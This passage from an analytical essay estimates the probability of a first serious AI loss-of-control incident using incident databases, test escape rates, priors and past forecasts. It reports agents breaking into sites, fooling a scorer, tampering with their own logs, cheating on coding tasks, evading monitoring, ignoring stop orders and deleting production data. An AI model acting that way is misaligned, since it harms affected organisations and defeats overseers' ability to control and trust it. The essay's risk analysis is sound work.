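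The later figures don't continue the trend. Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the July count passed 300, nearly double June's. The month to 12 March already had 319 incidents, and if the winter's growth had continued, July would have had more than 1,500. Unless the Observatory changed its method, the count must have fallen considerably after March and then recovered. News of the Hugging Face intrusion broke in mid-July and may have led more people to post about their own agents.

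Other counts rise when people start looking. Asymmetric Security began its investigation only days before it published, after reports that OpenAI agents had hacked government sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who started searching after Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. The volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching old logs. A chart of these cases by date of discovery would show a surge in the second half of 2026, although some of them happened in the winter and spring.

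Many incidents also go unrecorded. As Eastern Eye points out, someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and report it publicly before it can enter the Observatory's data. Most people who do this are software developers. An agent in a bank's back office could misbehave for weeks without anyone posting a screenshot. If agents get better at hiding what they do, people will notice fewer incidents, so a falling count could mean either that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding more.

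### Can the count itself be forecast?

One team of forecasters trained a statistical model on the AI Incident Database and predicted 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. Over five years, that is annual growth of 43% to 62%.

The forecasters used a Poisson regression, which treats incidents as independent events and multiplies their expected number by a constant factor each year. They let this factor change around 2021, when the counts began to climb, and gave recent years more weight. They ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to find a range that should contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

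To test the model, they trained it on earlier years, predicted the totals for 2022 to 2024 and compared these with the actual figures. Their benchmark extended the recent average. The model didn't beat the benchmark every year, but it did much better in 2024, when the count surged. The test is weak because an average of past years always lags behind a growing count, so almost any model with built-in growth would have beaten the benchmark in 2024. They also used the errors from this test to set the width of the model's ranges, so the test can't independently confirm those ranges.

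The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If Irregular is right about the break-ins during its tests, a single fault caused incidents with models from several companies. When incidents cluster like this, yearly totals vary more than a Poisson model allows. One person compiled half of the reports in the database, so the count partly depends on how much time that person has. The model also assumes that the number of incidents will keep growing forever, although growth would probably slow once most organisations had adopted AI.

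The forecast covers all kinds of recorded incidents, and the team expected misuse, misinformation and system safety failures to grow fastest. It could help predict the first serious loss-of-control incident only if such incidents stayed a constant share of the total. In that case, a 2% yearly chance would rise to 11% with six times as many incidents, or 20% with eleven times as many. The forecaster would still need another source for the original 2%.

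### Rates measured in tests

Unlike the databases, tests have a known number of runs, so we can calculate how often incidents occur. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of its hacking tests. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate was probably between 5% and 14%.

This rate applies only to the conditions of those runs, which are very different from those of an office assistant that books meeting rooms. The agents were trying to hack something, they had an open route to the internet, and a faulty prompt made their task seem unsolvable.

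Small changes in a test can greatly change its results. *The Missing Boundary*, one of the studies Bouke reviews, varied how far an agent's limits had been weakened and whether the agent had a way to cross them. The rate of loss of control ranged from 0% to 55% across the four combinations. In *ImpossibleBench*, which Bouke also reviews, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. When researchers let it flag a task for a human, it cheated on 9%.

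A rate also depends on how long the agent may keep trying. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task, stop safely or escape its limits, and any of these ends the run. Otherwise it tries again, until it reaches the maximum number of attempts, *K*. If the chances stay constant, then

P(escape within *K* attempts) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

where *e* is the chance of an escape at each attempt, and *h* is the chance that the run ends at that attempt for any reason. Consider two imaginary agents, one persistent and one quick to finish or give up:

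| Agent | Escapes, per attempt | Finishes or stops, per attempt | Escapes within 10 attempts | Escapes within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 1% | 1% | 9% | 43% |
| Quick | 4.6% | 45.4% | 9% | 9% |

In a test with a limit of ten attempts, these agents would look equally dangerous, even though the quick agent is more than four times as likely to escape on any given attempt. Raising the limit adds almost nothing to the quick agent's total risk, because it rarely makes more than a few attempts, but it makes the persistent agent much more dangerous. A tester therefore can't divide a 9% rate by ten to get the chance of escape per attempt, or multiply it by ten to predict the result with a limit of 100.

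An agent can't end a run by completing an impossible task. If it also never gives up and nobody stops it, it will eventually escape, however small *e* is. OpenAI's agents came close to this situation in July because, by the company's account, they rarely gave up on the unsolved tasks.

The chance of escape, which Bouke writes as *e*, also depends on both the agent's behaviour and how well its surroundings contain it. It is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden, multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. In one experiment, a model tried a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A tester who counted only the successes would report 12% and miss that the model had tried in almost every run.

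Developers often run many agents at once. If each has a 0.1% chance of escaping and they act independently, the chance that at least one of 1,200 escapes is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

But agents that share a model, a task and a network may nearly all escape or nearly all behave. Without assuming independence, the answer could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

Bouke audited 102 evaluations and found none that published everything needed to estimate these chances. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the test. To predict real-world incidents, a forecaster would also need to know how many attempts agents make outside tests each year, and under what conditions.

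Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to use models' behaviour on smaller tests to predict which are most dangerous in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). They used 29 tasks to measure whether each of 13 models pursues goals that people don't intend, has the skills to do harm and can evade monitoring. Then they multiplied the three scores, so a model that scores near zero on any of them gets a low overall score.

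They compared the models' total scores with their behavior in 400 contained test cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and another model, GPT-4.1, missed it when reviewing the record. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual scenarios it fell to 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation.

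Capability alone didn't explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar skills, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, apparently because they differed in how well they evaded monitoring. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts like Amodei's that hold behaviour fixed and extrapolate only the growth in skill.

The sample was small, though, and five of the 13 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if all 13 were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers also built their scenarios from the same factors as the score, such as self-preservation and deception, so a strong correlation means less than it would with real incidents.

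A high correlation doesn't give a probability, either. The score could rank every model correctly without showing whether the worst one will cause a disaster once in ten years or once in a thousand. Someone who already has an estimate could still use the score to decide whether to raise that estimate when a company releases a new model.

### An event that has never happened

A record without any serious incidents still contains some information, because a high rate would probably have produced one by now. Suppose that serious incidents happen at a constant but unknown rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). Suppose also that, before looking at the record, a forecaster considers every value of λ equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. Bayes' rule then gives each possible rate the weight *T*e^(−λ*T*). Averaging over these weights, the chance of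 another *s* years without a serious incident is

∫₀^∞ *T*e^(−λ*T*) e^(−λ*s*) dλ = *T* / (*T* + *s*)

The chance of at least one serious incident in those years is therefore *s*/(*T* + *s*).

The estimate depends on when the count starts. If it starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, four years without a serious incident give a chance of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, for the next year. If it starts in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College established AI as a field, 70 years without one give 1/(70 + 1), or 1.4%.

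Giving 1960 the same weight as 2026 seems wrong, since the computers of 1960 could not have caused such an incident. A forecaster can instead weight each year by its *exposure*, or how much opportunity there was for an incident. Suppose exposure has doubled every year since ChatGPT. If the first year counts as 1, past exposure is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and next year's is 16. The chance of an incident next year is then 16/(15 + 16), or 52%.

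If exposure doubles every year, the start date hardly matters, and the result depends mainly on the growth rate. Even counting from 1956 gives a probability of just over 50%, because the next year always contains slightly more exposure than all the earlier years together.

The choice of prior also matters. A flat prior treats a rate of 100 disasters a year as just as likely as a rate of one a century. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to low rates and changes the formula to 1 − √(*T*/(*T* + *s*)).

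| Start date and exposure | Past exposure | Next year's exposure | Chance, flat prior | Chance, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, constant | 70 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT, constant | 4 | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| ChatGPT, growing 50% a year | 8.1 | 5.1 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT, doubling yearly | 15 | 16 | 52% | 30% |
| ChatGPT, tripling yearly | 40 | 81 | 67% | 43% |

These estimates range from 0.7% to 67%, though every row has zero serious incidents. It is also unclear what to count as exposure. We could count agents, but a thousand agents that book flights probably add less risk than one hacking test with the safeguards switched off. Each agent also adds less risk if developers improve their monitoring.

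A more basic problem is that nothing in the formula is specific to AI. With constant exposure, it gives the same 20% for any event that hasn't happened since ChatGPT's release, including an asteroid destroying a capital city. It also gives inconsistent answers when someone divides an event into parts. It gives a 20% chance of any serious incident, but it also gives 20% for each of ten kinds of serious incident considered separately, which implies an 89% chance of at least one if they are independent.

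The formula is therefore more useful for checking an estimate than for producing one. Insiders who feel almost certain of a major event within a year must believe that the next year will be much more dangerous than the last four together. Rapid growth in the use of agents could be part of their reason. But even if exposure tripled every year, the formula would still give a one-in-three chance of no major event in the next year. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 1% has to explain why so little of this growth matters.

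### From minor incidents to a serious one

The number of minor incidents is another measure of exposure, if each one could have been serious. If each has a chance *p* of being serious, the chance that none of *n* incidents is serious is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

The upper limit on the share of incidents that are serious is about 14% for Bouke's 22 cases and 0.19% for the Observatory's 1,600. The Observatory recorded about 200 incidents a month, or 2,400 a year. If 0.19% of those were serious, there would be four or five serious incidents next year. The true share could also be zero, so the record rules out very little.

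With a flat prior on the share of incidents that are serious, the chance of at least one serious incident among the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), or 60% for the next 2,400. This is nearly the same formula as before, with incidents in place of years. Missing reports hardly change the result. If the Observatory records only one incident in ten, the true past and future counts are both ten times larger, and the chance is still 60%.

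This 60% estimate isn't credible, because the calculation assumes that any of the 1,600 incidents could have become a billion-dollar disaster. In August, according to Arab 48, an Australian user's agent removed another person from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. It is hard to see how that could have led to a power cut, even with very bad luck.

A near miss is informative when a disaster would need only the same causes plus one or two further failures. In one case collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a coding agent published malicious packages in npm, a live public software registry, and kept going after its user told it to stop. If a widely used program had installed one of those packages, the damage could have spread to many companies. In another case, Claude Code deleted a whole production system containing two and a half years of student work, a mistake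 that could have injured someone if it had happened in a hospital.

Near misses are a poor guide to disasters that have different causes. For months, Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. More cases like that would be evidence that chatbots often make things up, but wouldn't help us estimate how likely an agent is to attack a bank. An agent capable of planning a takeover might also avoid small violations that would give it away, so there could be few near misses before a disaster.

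People's reactions also weaken the link between near misses and disasters. A year with many near misses could be followed by a safer one if developers fix the cause of each, or by a more dangerous one if they conclude that their defences worked and relax. This makes it risky to assume that a fixed share of near misses will turn into disasters.

With good data on costs, a forecaster could extrapolate from medium-sized losses to large ones. Suppose ten incidents a year each cost at least $1 million. If incidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in cost, we should expect 0.01 a year above $1 billion, which is a 1% chance of at least one in a given year. If they become only three times rarer, we should expect 0.37 a year, a 31% chance. The estimate depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as costs rise, and no one knows this for AI agents.

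The Observatory's scores measure how convincingly a post shows scheming, so they can't replace figures for damage. Arab 48 reports that a growing share of incidents fall into the more severe categories, especially for deception and misalignment, but that most incidents caused no great harm. The AI Security Institute called its own July case a "serious incident" although it found no real-world harm. A rise in this kind of severity may still be a bad sign, but it doesn't mean that damage is rising.

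The Institute for Security and Technology grades warning signs on a five-level scale according to where they appear. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real products. An agent wiped a database in a real product in 2025, so the incident record has been at level 2 since at least then. A move to a higher level would be a reason to raise a probability estimate, though the levels themselves aren't probabilities.

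Tommy Shaffer Shane, who helps run the Observatory, wants companies to report near misses and low-risk incidents as well as serious ones, according to Arab 48. Reports of blocked attempts would be especially useful because they would show how often only the last barrier stopped an agent from crossing a limit. Bouke found that only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. Companies rarely mention blocked attempts in their published incident reports, since they usually write these reports only after an agent has got through.

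## How did earlier predictions about AI fare?

People were predicting AI incidents well before autumn 2026, and some of their deadlines have passed. The clearest example is from Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, who publishes ten AI predictions every December. His list for 2025 ended with "The first real AI safety incident will occur."

### Toews's missing incident

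Toews meant an incident in which an AI system acts against human interests and outside human control. In December 2024 he believed that this had never happened in the real world, or at least that nobody had reported it. As examples, he said a model might secretly copy itself to another server to preserve itself, or hide its abilities from the people testing it because it had concluded that this would best advance whatever goals it had been given. The creator of a play-money market on Manifold, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, copied both examples into the market's description.

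He set almost no threshold for severity, so his prediction was much easier to fulfil than the insiders' prediction of a "major event". He thought the incident probably wouldn't harm anyone, and that people would detect and stop it before it did real damage. His evidence was recent research by Apollo Research and Anthropic, in which models had deceived people or pretended to share their developers' aims. He expected the same behaviour to appear outside the laboratory within a year.

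Toews (2025) marked this prediction "Wrong" at the end of the year in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. He considered one candidate, an espionage campaign that Anthropic had recently disclosed. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group got around Claude's safety training and set it to hack into selected organisations with little supervision. Toews excluded the campaign because the hackers had chosen the goals and directed the high-level actions, and Claude had done what its users wanted. The campaign wouldn't count as a loss-of-control incident either, because it was misuse.

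Toews may have judged his own prediction too harshly. In 2025, an agent wiped a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues later found 65 credible cases of scheming or related behaviour in the month from 12 October 2025. Most of those cases were minor, and some may have been plain errors. But Toews had predicted something nearly harmless, so a case could be minor and still count.

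His standard had also become stricter. In December 2024 it was enough for a model to deceive people in pursuit of a goal it had been given. A year later he required a system to be "formulating and acting on its own goals" in explicit conflict with what its users intended.

The difference matters for the Hugging Face intrusion, which began a little over six months after Toews's deadline. Fowler (2026), who covered a security conference for Mastercard, writes that OpenAI's agents launched the attack without human prompting. They also tried to fool an automated scorer and tampered with records of their own actions. The intrusion fits the original description well, except that the agents did more damage than Toews expected. Whether it fits the later wording is less clear, because the agents were still looking for flags that OpenAI had told them to find.

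The date of the first incident can also become earlier as people search old records. Anthropic did not discover Claude Opus 4.6's January 2026 break-in until September. If the break-in had happened a month earlier, it would have fallen within the period Toews's prediction covered, but he could not have known about it when he graded himself.

### What one market can tell us

The creator of the Manifold market promised to settle it by Toews's verdict, whatever anyone else thought. The price was 48% in late April 2025 and, according to Manifold, 40% in late October. Since the answer was no, the Brier scores are

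April: (0.48 − 0)² ≈ 0.23  
October: (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16

The April price had a Brier score (lower is better) just below the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. The October price scored better, but only because of how things turned out. If Toews had graded the prediction "Right", the April price would have scored 0.27 and the October price 0.36.

One outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether the traders were well calibrated. Suppose we thought it equally likely that the true chance in October was 40%, as the price implied, or only 20%. The chance of a "no" was 60% in the first case and 80% in the second, so seeing a "no" should raise our confidence in the 20% figure only from 50% to 57%. A set of 100 unrelated questions priced at 40% would be a much better test. If the market were calibrated, between 30 and 50 of them would usually come true, so ten would be strong evidence that its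 prices were too high.

The change in price is more informative than the score. In late April the year had 247 days left, and in late October it had 62. If the hazard rate had stayed constant and nothing had happened in between, the price should have fallen to

1 − 0.52^(62/247) ≈ 15%

The price fell only to 40%, which implies that traders thought the danger per day had tripled. Some may have thought so, since agents were improving, but they were also betting on Toews's judgement, and he could still decide that something earlier in the year had counted. One trader wrote that he would have pushed the price down to 20% if Toews hadn't been the judge, because he had found many of Toews's earlier verdicts questionable.

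That trader opened a stricter market, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*. One of its options was a serious incident caused by a misaligned agent, where "serious" meant a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage. Someone also had to demonstrate that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally. Another user thought nothing would ever meet that standard. Yet in late May the option stood at 47%, about the same as the April figure for Toews's nearly harmless incident. The two estimates seem hard to reconcile, though few people were trading in either market.

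The billion-dollar market did better on this test. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, the price for an incident by the end of 2025 fell from 15% in July to 8% in late October. If the risk per month had stayed constant, the price would have fallen to about 6%. The clear threshold may have helped, because traders could see that no incident had come close to it.

### Other predictions of incidents

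In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Gary Marcus, the critic quoted earlier on attacks against power stations, recounts his December 2022 prediction in WIRED that 2023 would see the first death related to a chatbot, perhaps by suicide. A few months after the prediction, news outlets reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow and his therapist held the chatbot partly responsible. Marcus accepted that nobody could fully establish the cause and that the man had already been vulnerable. The prediction still came true as worded, because it required only that the death be related to a chatbot, not that a chatbot caused it.

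Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicted in spring 2025 that an attack using AI agents was about a year away. According to Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* (2025), he expected it to come from criminals rather than a government. He thought they would use a less controlled model, because products from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were good at refusing to help. The espionage campaign came within the year, but a state-sponsored group ran it, using Claude. Mandia also said that people probably wouldn't know an AI had done it, so if no attack had come to light, he could have said that one happened unnoticed. In this case, Anthropic announced the attack publicly.

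The third case comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field. The 2025 edition predicted that a cyberattack driven by deepfakes or agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this forecast "Partial". AI risks did reach the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, but the graders couldn't establish that an attack had triggered an emergency debate. "Miss" seems fairer, because the forecast required that.

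| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted event | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | December 2022 | First death related to a chatbot | End of 2023 | Happened, though the chatbot's part in it is uncertain |
| Toews | December 2024 | First real AI safety incident | End of 2025 | Did not happen, by his own verdict |
| Mandia, in Axios | Spring 2025 | Cyberattack that uses AI agents | About spring 2026 | Happened, with a different kind of attacker and model |
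| State of AI Report | 2025 | Attack triggers first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security | Autumn 2026 | No such debate established |

Two out of four is not a usable success rate, because these cases came from a few searches for forecasters who were already well known, not from a systematic search. People also tend to remember and repeat the predictions that came true, and Marcus has written about his several times.

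The successful predictions were also about different kinds of event. Marcus predicted harm from a conversation and Mandia predicted misuse. Of the settled predictions, only Toews's was about loss of control, the kind of event that matters most here, and it missed by about half a year. The State of AI forecast required both an attack and a particular political response, and it failed on the response. The insiders' predictions were easier to get right because they required only an event.

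Several other predictions can't be graded with any confidence. *Predictions 2024*, from the market research firm Forrester, said that people would publicly blame at least three data breaches that year on AI-generated code. Infosecurity Magazine (2023) gives a fuller version, which also covers flaws in outside software that the AI had recommended. To check this, someone would have to find out what people publicly blamed for each of the year's breaches. A company may not know which tool wrote a faulty line of code, and has little reason to announce it if it does.

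The espionage campaign also makes one of Marcus's later predictions hard to settle, because the result depends on what counts as "large-scale". In a list for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*, Marcus wrote with low confidence that "we may well see" a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. Metaculus (2025) showed a 19% chance of this, based on only three forecasters. Their Brier score was 0.66, which is very poor, if the campaign was large enough to count, and 0.04, which is very good, if it wasn't.

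Other predictions fall due at the end of 2026:

- Gartner (2025), another research firm, expects more than 2,000 legal claims over "death by AI". A report on the same day by SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the figure as 1,000, so a total of 1,500 could start an argument.
- Forrester's *Predictions 2026* says that a company's use of AI agents will cause a public breach and lead to employees being dismissed. As with the NATO debate, both parts have to happen.
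- Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* asks about damage of more than $100 million in 2026, a tenth of California's financial threshold. It stood at 25% in May, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

The last of these is the closest to a forecast of the first serious incident. But a "no" would be only weak evidence that the traders were wrong, because they thought "no" was three times as likely as "yes".

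### How good are forecasts of what AI can do?

Many more forecasts about AI's abilities have been settled than forecasts about incidents. The ability forecasts are most relevant to Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months, which is also about an ability.

Some experienced forecasters have badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models reached the gold-medal standard that year, although Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that none solved the hardest problem. That forecast's Brier score was 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

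This single outcome is more informative than the one in Toews's market, because events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% should happen only about once in 43 times. Either the superforecasters were unlucky or they had misjudged the technology. People may quote this example because the forecast was so wrong. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters about AI, found a broader error in the same direction. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

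Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, made the opposite mistake. In forecasts she recorded in December 2024 for the end of 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. A forecaster can overestimate progress in general and still miss a sudden jump, the kind of change Amodei's scenario depends on.

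She greatly underestimated revenue. She expected the leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion in annualised revenue by December 2025, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey, which gave her a starting figure of $4.5 billion for the end of 2024. A friend of hers estimated $6.4 billion. If she had applied the same growth to that figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion, which is still too low.

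### When do the effects appear?

Executives have often expected AI to change the world sooner than it did. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans, Sam Altman thought fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. In mid-January 2026, the centre wrote that none of this had happened.

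Amodei's forecast was about both what AI could do and how much programmers would use it. AI might be able to write 90% of the world's code while most programmers still wrote their own, because they enjoyed it or because their employers didn't allow the tools. He could easily have been right about Anthropic's own coding agent and wrong about everyone else. The forecast's failure doesn't show whether he misjudged AI's ability or its use.

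The technology itself seems to have fallen short of Altman's forecast. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website. Toews gave a similar reason for another of his failed predictions, that web-browsing agents would become a mainstream product. The agents worked well in demonstrations but not reliably enough for everyday use, so slow adoption by customers doesn't fully explain the miss.

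The table separates forecasts about what AI can do from forecasts about its effects. "Too low" means that more happened than the forecaster expected.

| Forecast for 2025 | Mainly about | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: gold at the mathematics olympiad | Ability | Too low |
| Cotra: most benchmark scores | Ability | Too high |
| Cotra: FrontierMath | Ability | Too low |
| Musk: chatbots smarter than humans | Ability | Too high |
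| Altman: autonomous AIs in the workforce | Both | Too high |
| Amodei: 90% of code | Both | Too high |
| Toews: robotaxis with a tenth of the ride-hailing market in five US cities | Effects | Too high; they managed three |
| Cotra: AI companies' revenue | Effects | Too low |

Cotra mostly overestimated AI's abilities and underestimated its effects, the reverse of what people often say forecasters do. The State of AI Report has a larger record, with 69 graded forecasts since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses. It shows no clear difference in accuracy between forecasts about research and the rest. Those labelled "research" came true 10 times out of 18 and the others 23 times out of 51, a gap that chance could easily produce.

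All three executives did err in the same direction, though. This is weak evidence that Amodei's six to twelve months is also too short, because there are only three forecasts and a writer chose them for being wrong. Marcus, who usually doubts that change will be rapid, counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many of these were predictions that something would stay roughly the same, such as that AI models would continue to make things up. Such predictions are easier to get right than predictions of a first event, and he put the cyberattack in his low-confidence group.

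Vague predictions of change also do well. Toews marked five of his ten predictions for 2025 as right, and four of those were that some activity would grow or take shape, such as plans for data centres in space. Most of his misses needed something to reach a definite threshold. The list he graded also differed slightly from the one Radical Ventures had summarised a year earlier. The prediction about robotaxis had replaced one that the payments company Klarna had exaggerated its use of AI. The insiders' "major event" is vague enough that they could probably find something to fit it in most years.

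### Does a slow rollout mean a late disaster?

Slow adoption of AI is a poor reason to expect a serious incident to come late. AI can write 90% of all code only if most of the world's programmers change how they work, whereas a serious incident requires only one group of agents to get out of control once. The agents don't have to be reliable, either. An agent that fails at most office tasks may still delete the wrong database, and a group that fails to break into 999 companies may succeed with the next one.

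A dangerous ability can go unused for a while. When Mandia made his prediction, Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Axios that criminals might already be able to carry out such attacks but had little reason to, because simpler methods still made them plenty of money. The first group that Anthropic caught worked for a state, which may have had other motives. Loss of control depends less on criminals' incentives and more on whether developers give capable agents a difficult task and a way to escape.

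Toews's prediction gives a rough idea of how long the delay between a demonstrated ability and a real incident can be. He relied on experiments from December 2024, in which models deceived people under test conditions. The Hugging Face intrusion, the first large case that fits his description, came 19 months later. If Amodei's swarm became capable in the spring of 2027 and the delay was the same, the disaster would come in late 2028. One case can't establish a typical delay, and the delay may well be shorter now that companies run thousands of agents. But the insiders' predictions require both that the ability arrives soon and that the delay is short, and only forecasts of the ability have much of a track record.

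It will be a very long time before track records help us judge forecasts of the most extreme outcomes. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that, by the end of 2026, people would permanently lose control of some population of AI systems, in a way that even the US military couldn't reverse. Christiano gave a 4% chance of a similar catastrophe over a year that began in September. If both had been forecasting the same event, a year without it would give them Brier scores of 0.000025 and 0.0016, and would hardly change anyone's view of who was right. It would take 84 such years in a row to favour her estimate over his by 20 to 1.

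## How did predictions of first disasters fare in other technologies?

It is too early to check most forecasts of serious AI incidents, but engineers and officials have been predicting first disasters in other technologies since the 1950s. Nuclear engineers calculated the risk of a meltdown before any large commercial reactor had one. NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk differed by a factor of a thousand. US officials warned for 25 years of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a computer attack as sudden and damaging as Japan's attack on the American fleet in 1941.

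### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so its core can melt if the plant loses cooling. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst such accident could kill 3,400 people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. Like Christiano's 4%, this estimate was a statement of belief, and the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

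Some engineers had hoped to calculate the probability of a disaster instead. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 plan by the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for weapons. The plan treated a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so that analysts could study each link separately and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields.

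The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, finally gave a numerical estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the 60 people who worked on it over three years. The team drew *event trees*, which start with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They also drew *fault trees*, which start with the failure of a whole system and trace it back to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough to have known failure rates, so the team could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if it never had.

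Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the core melts once in 100,000 reactor-years. But an earthquake might both break the pipe and damage the emergency pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the cooling fails in one pipe break out of ten for reasons like this, meltdowns are ten times as frequent.

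Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a chance of one in 200 each year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980. They thought their accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. The report's summary compared the danger with everyday risks and natural disasters. According to the summary, an accident at one of 100 plants was about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people.

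Almost none of this confidence came from experience. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record ruled out, with 95% confidence, only melting rates above one in 67 per reactor-year, which is about 300 times the calculated rate. The rest of the confidence depended on the diagrams being right. The team accepted that nobody could prove the diagrams covered every sequence of failures, but thought they were unlikely to have missed an important one.

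After complaints from Congress, the commission asked a group of the study's critics and defenders to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too narrow. The data were thin, the statistics were sometimes wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate. But the study also did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make its figure too high. The reviewers still thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more, mainly to compare different kinds of accident.

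The commission accepted the criticism. On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission was withdrawing its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

### How surprising was Three Mile Island?

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve failed to close at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost cooling water, and the operators misunderstood its condition and turned off the emergency cooling. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, part of the uranium fuel melted, but nobody was injured or killed. By then, American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years.

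At a constant rate of one in 20,000, the chance of a core melt by March 1979 was

1 − e^(−400/20,000) ≈ 2%

The staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Carter set up, arrived at a much higher figure. In the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, they used WASH-1400 to calculate that there had been a 13% chance of an accident by that date on the study's best estimates, and an 80% chance on its upper limits.

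| Basis | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt, WASH-1400's estimate | 1 in 20,000 | 2% |
| Core melt, five times that estimate | 1 in 4,000 | 10% |
| Accident, commission staff's reading of the best estimates | About 1 in 2,900 | 13% |
| Accident, commission staff's reading of the upper limits | About 1 in 250 | 80% |

The staff's best estimate implies that accidents happen seven times as often as core melts, so they must have counted a wider class of accident. They wrote that accidents like Three Mile Island "should have been expected", and that WASH-1400 had not emphasised them because they added less to the public risk than severe meltdowns. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* also found the accident consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a small release of radioactivity.

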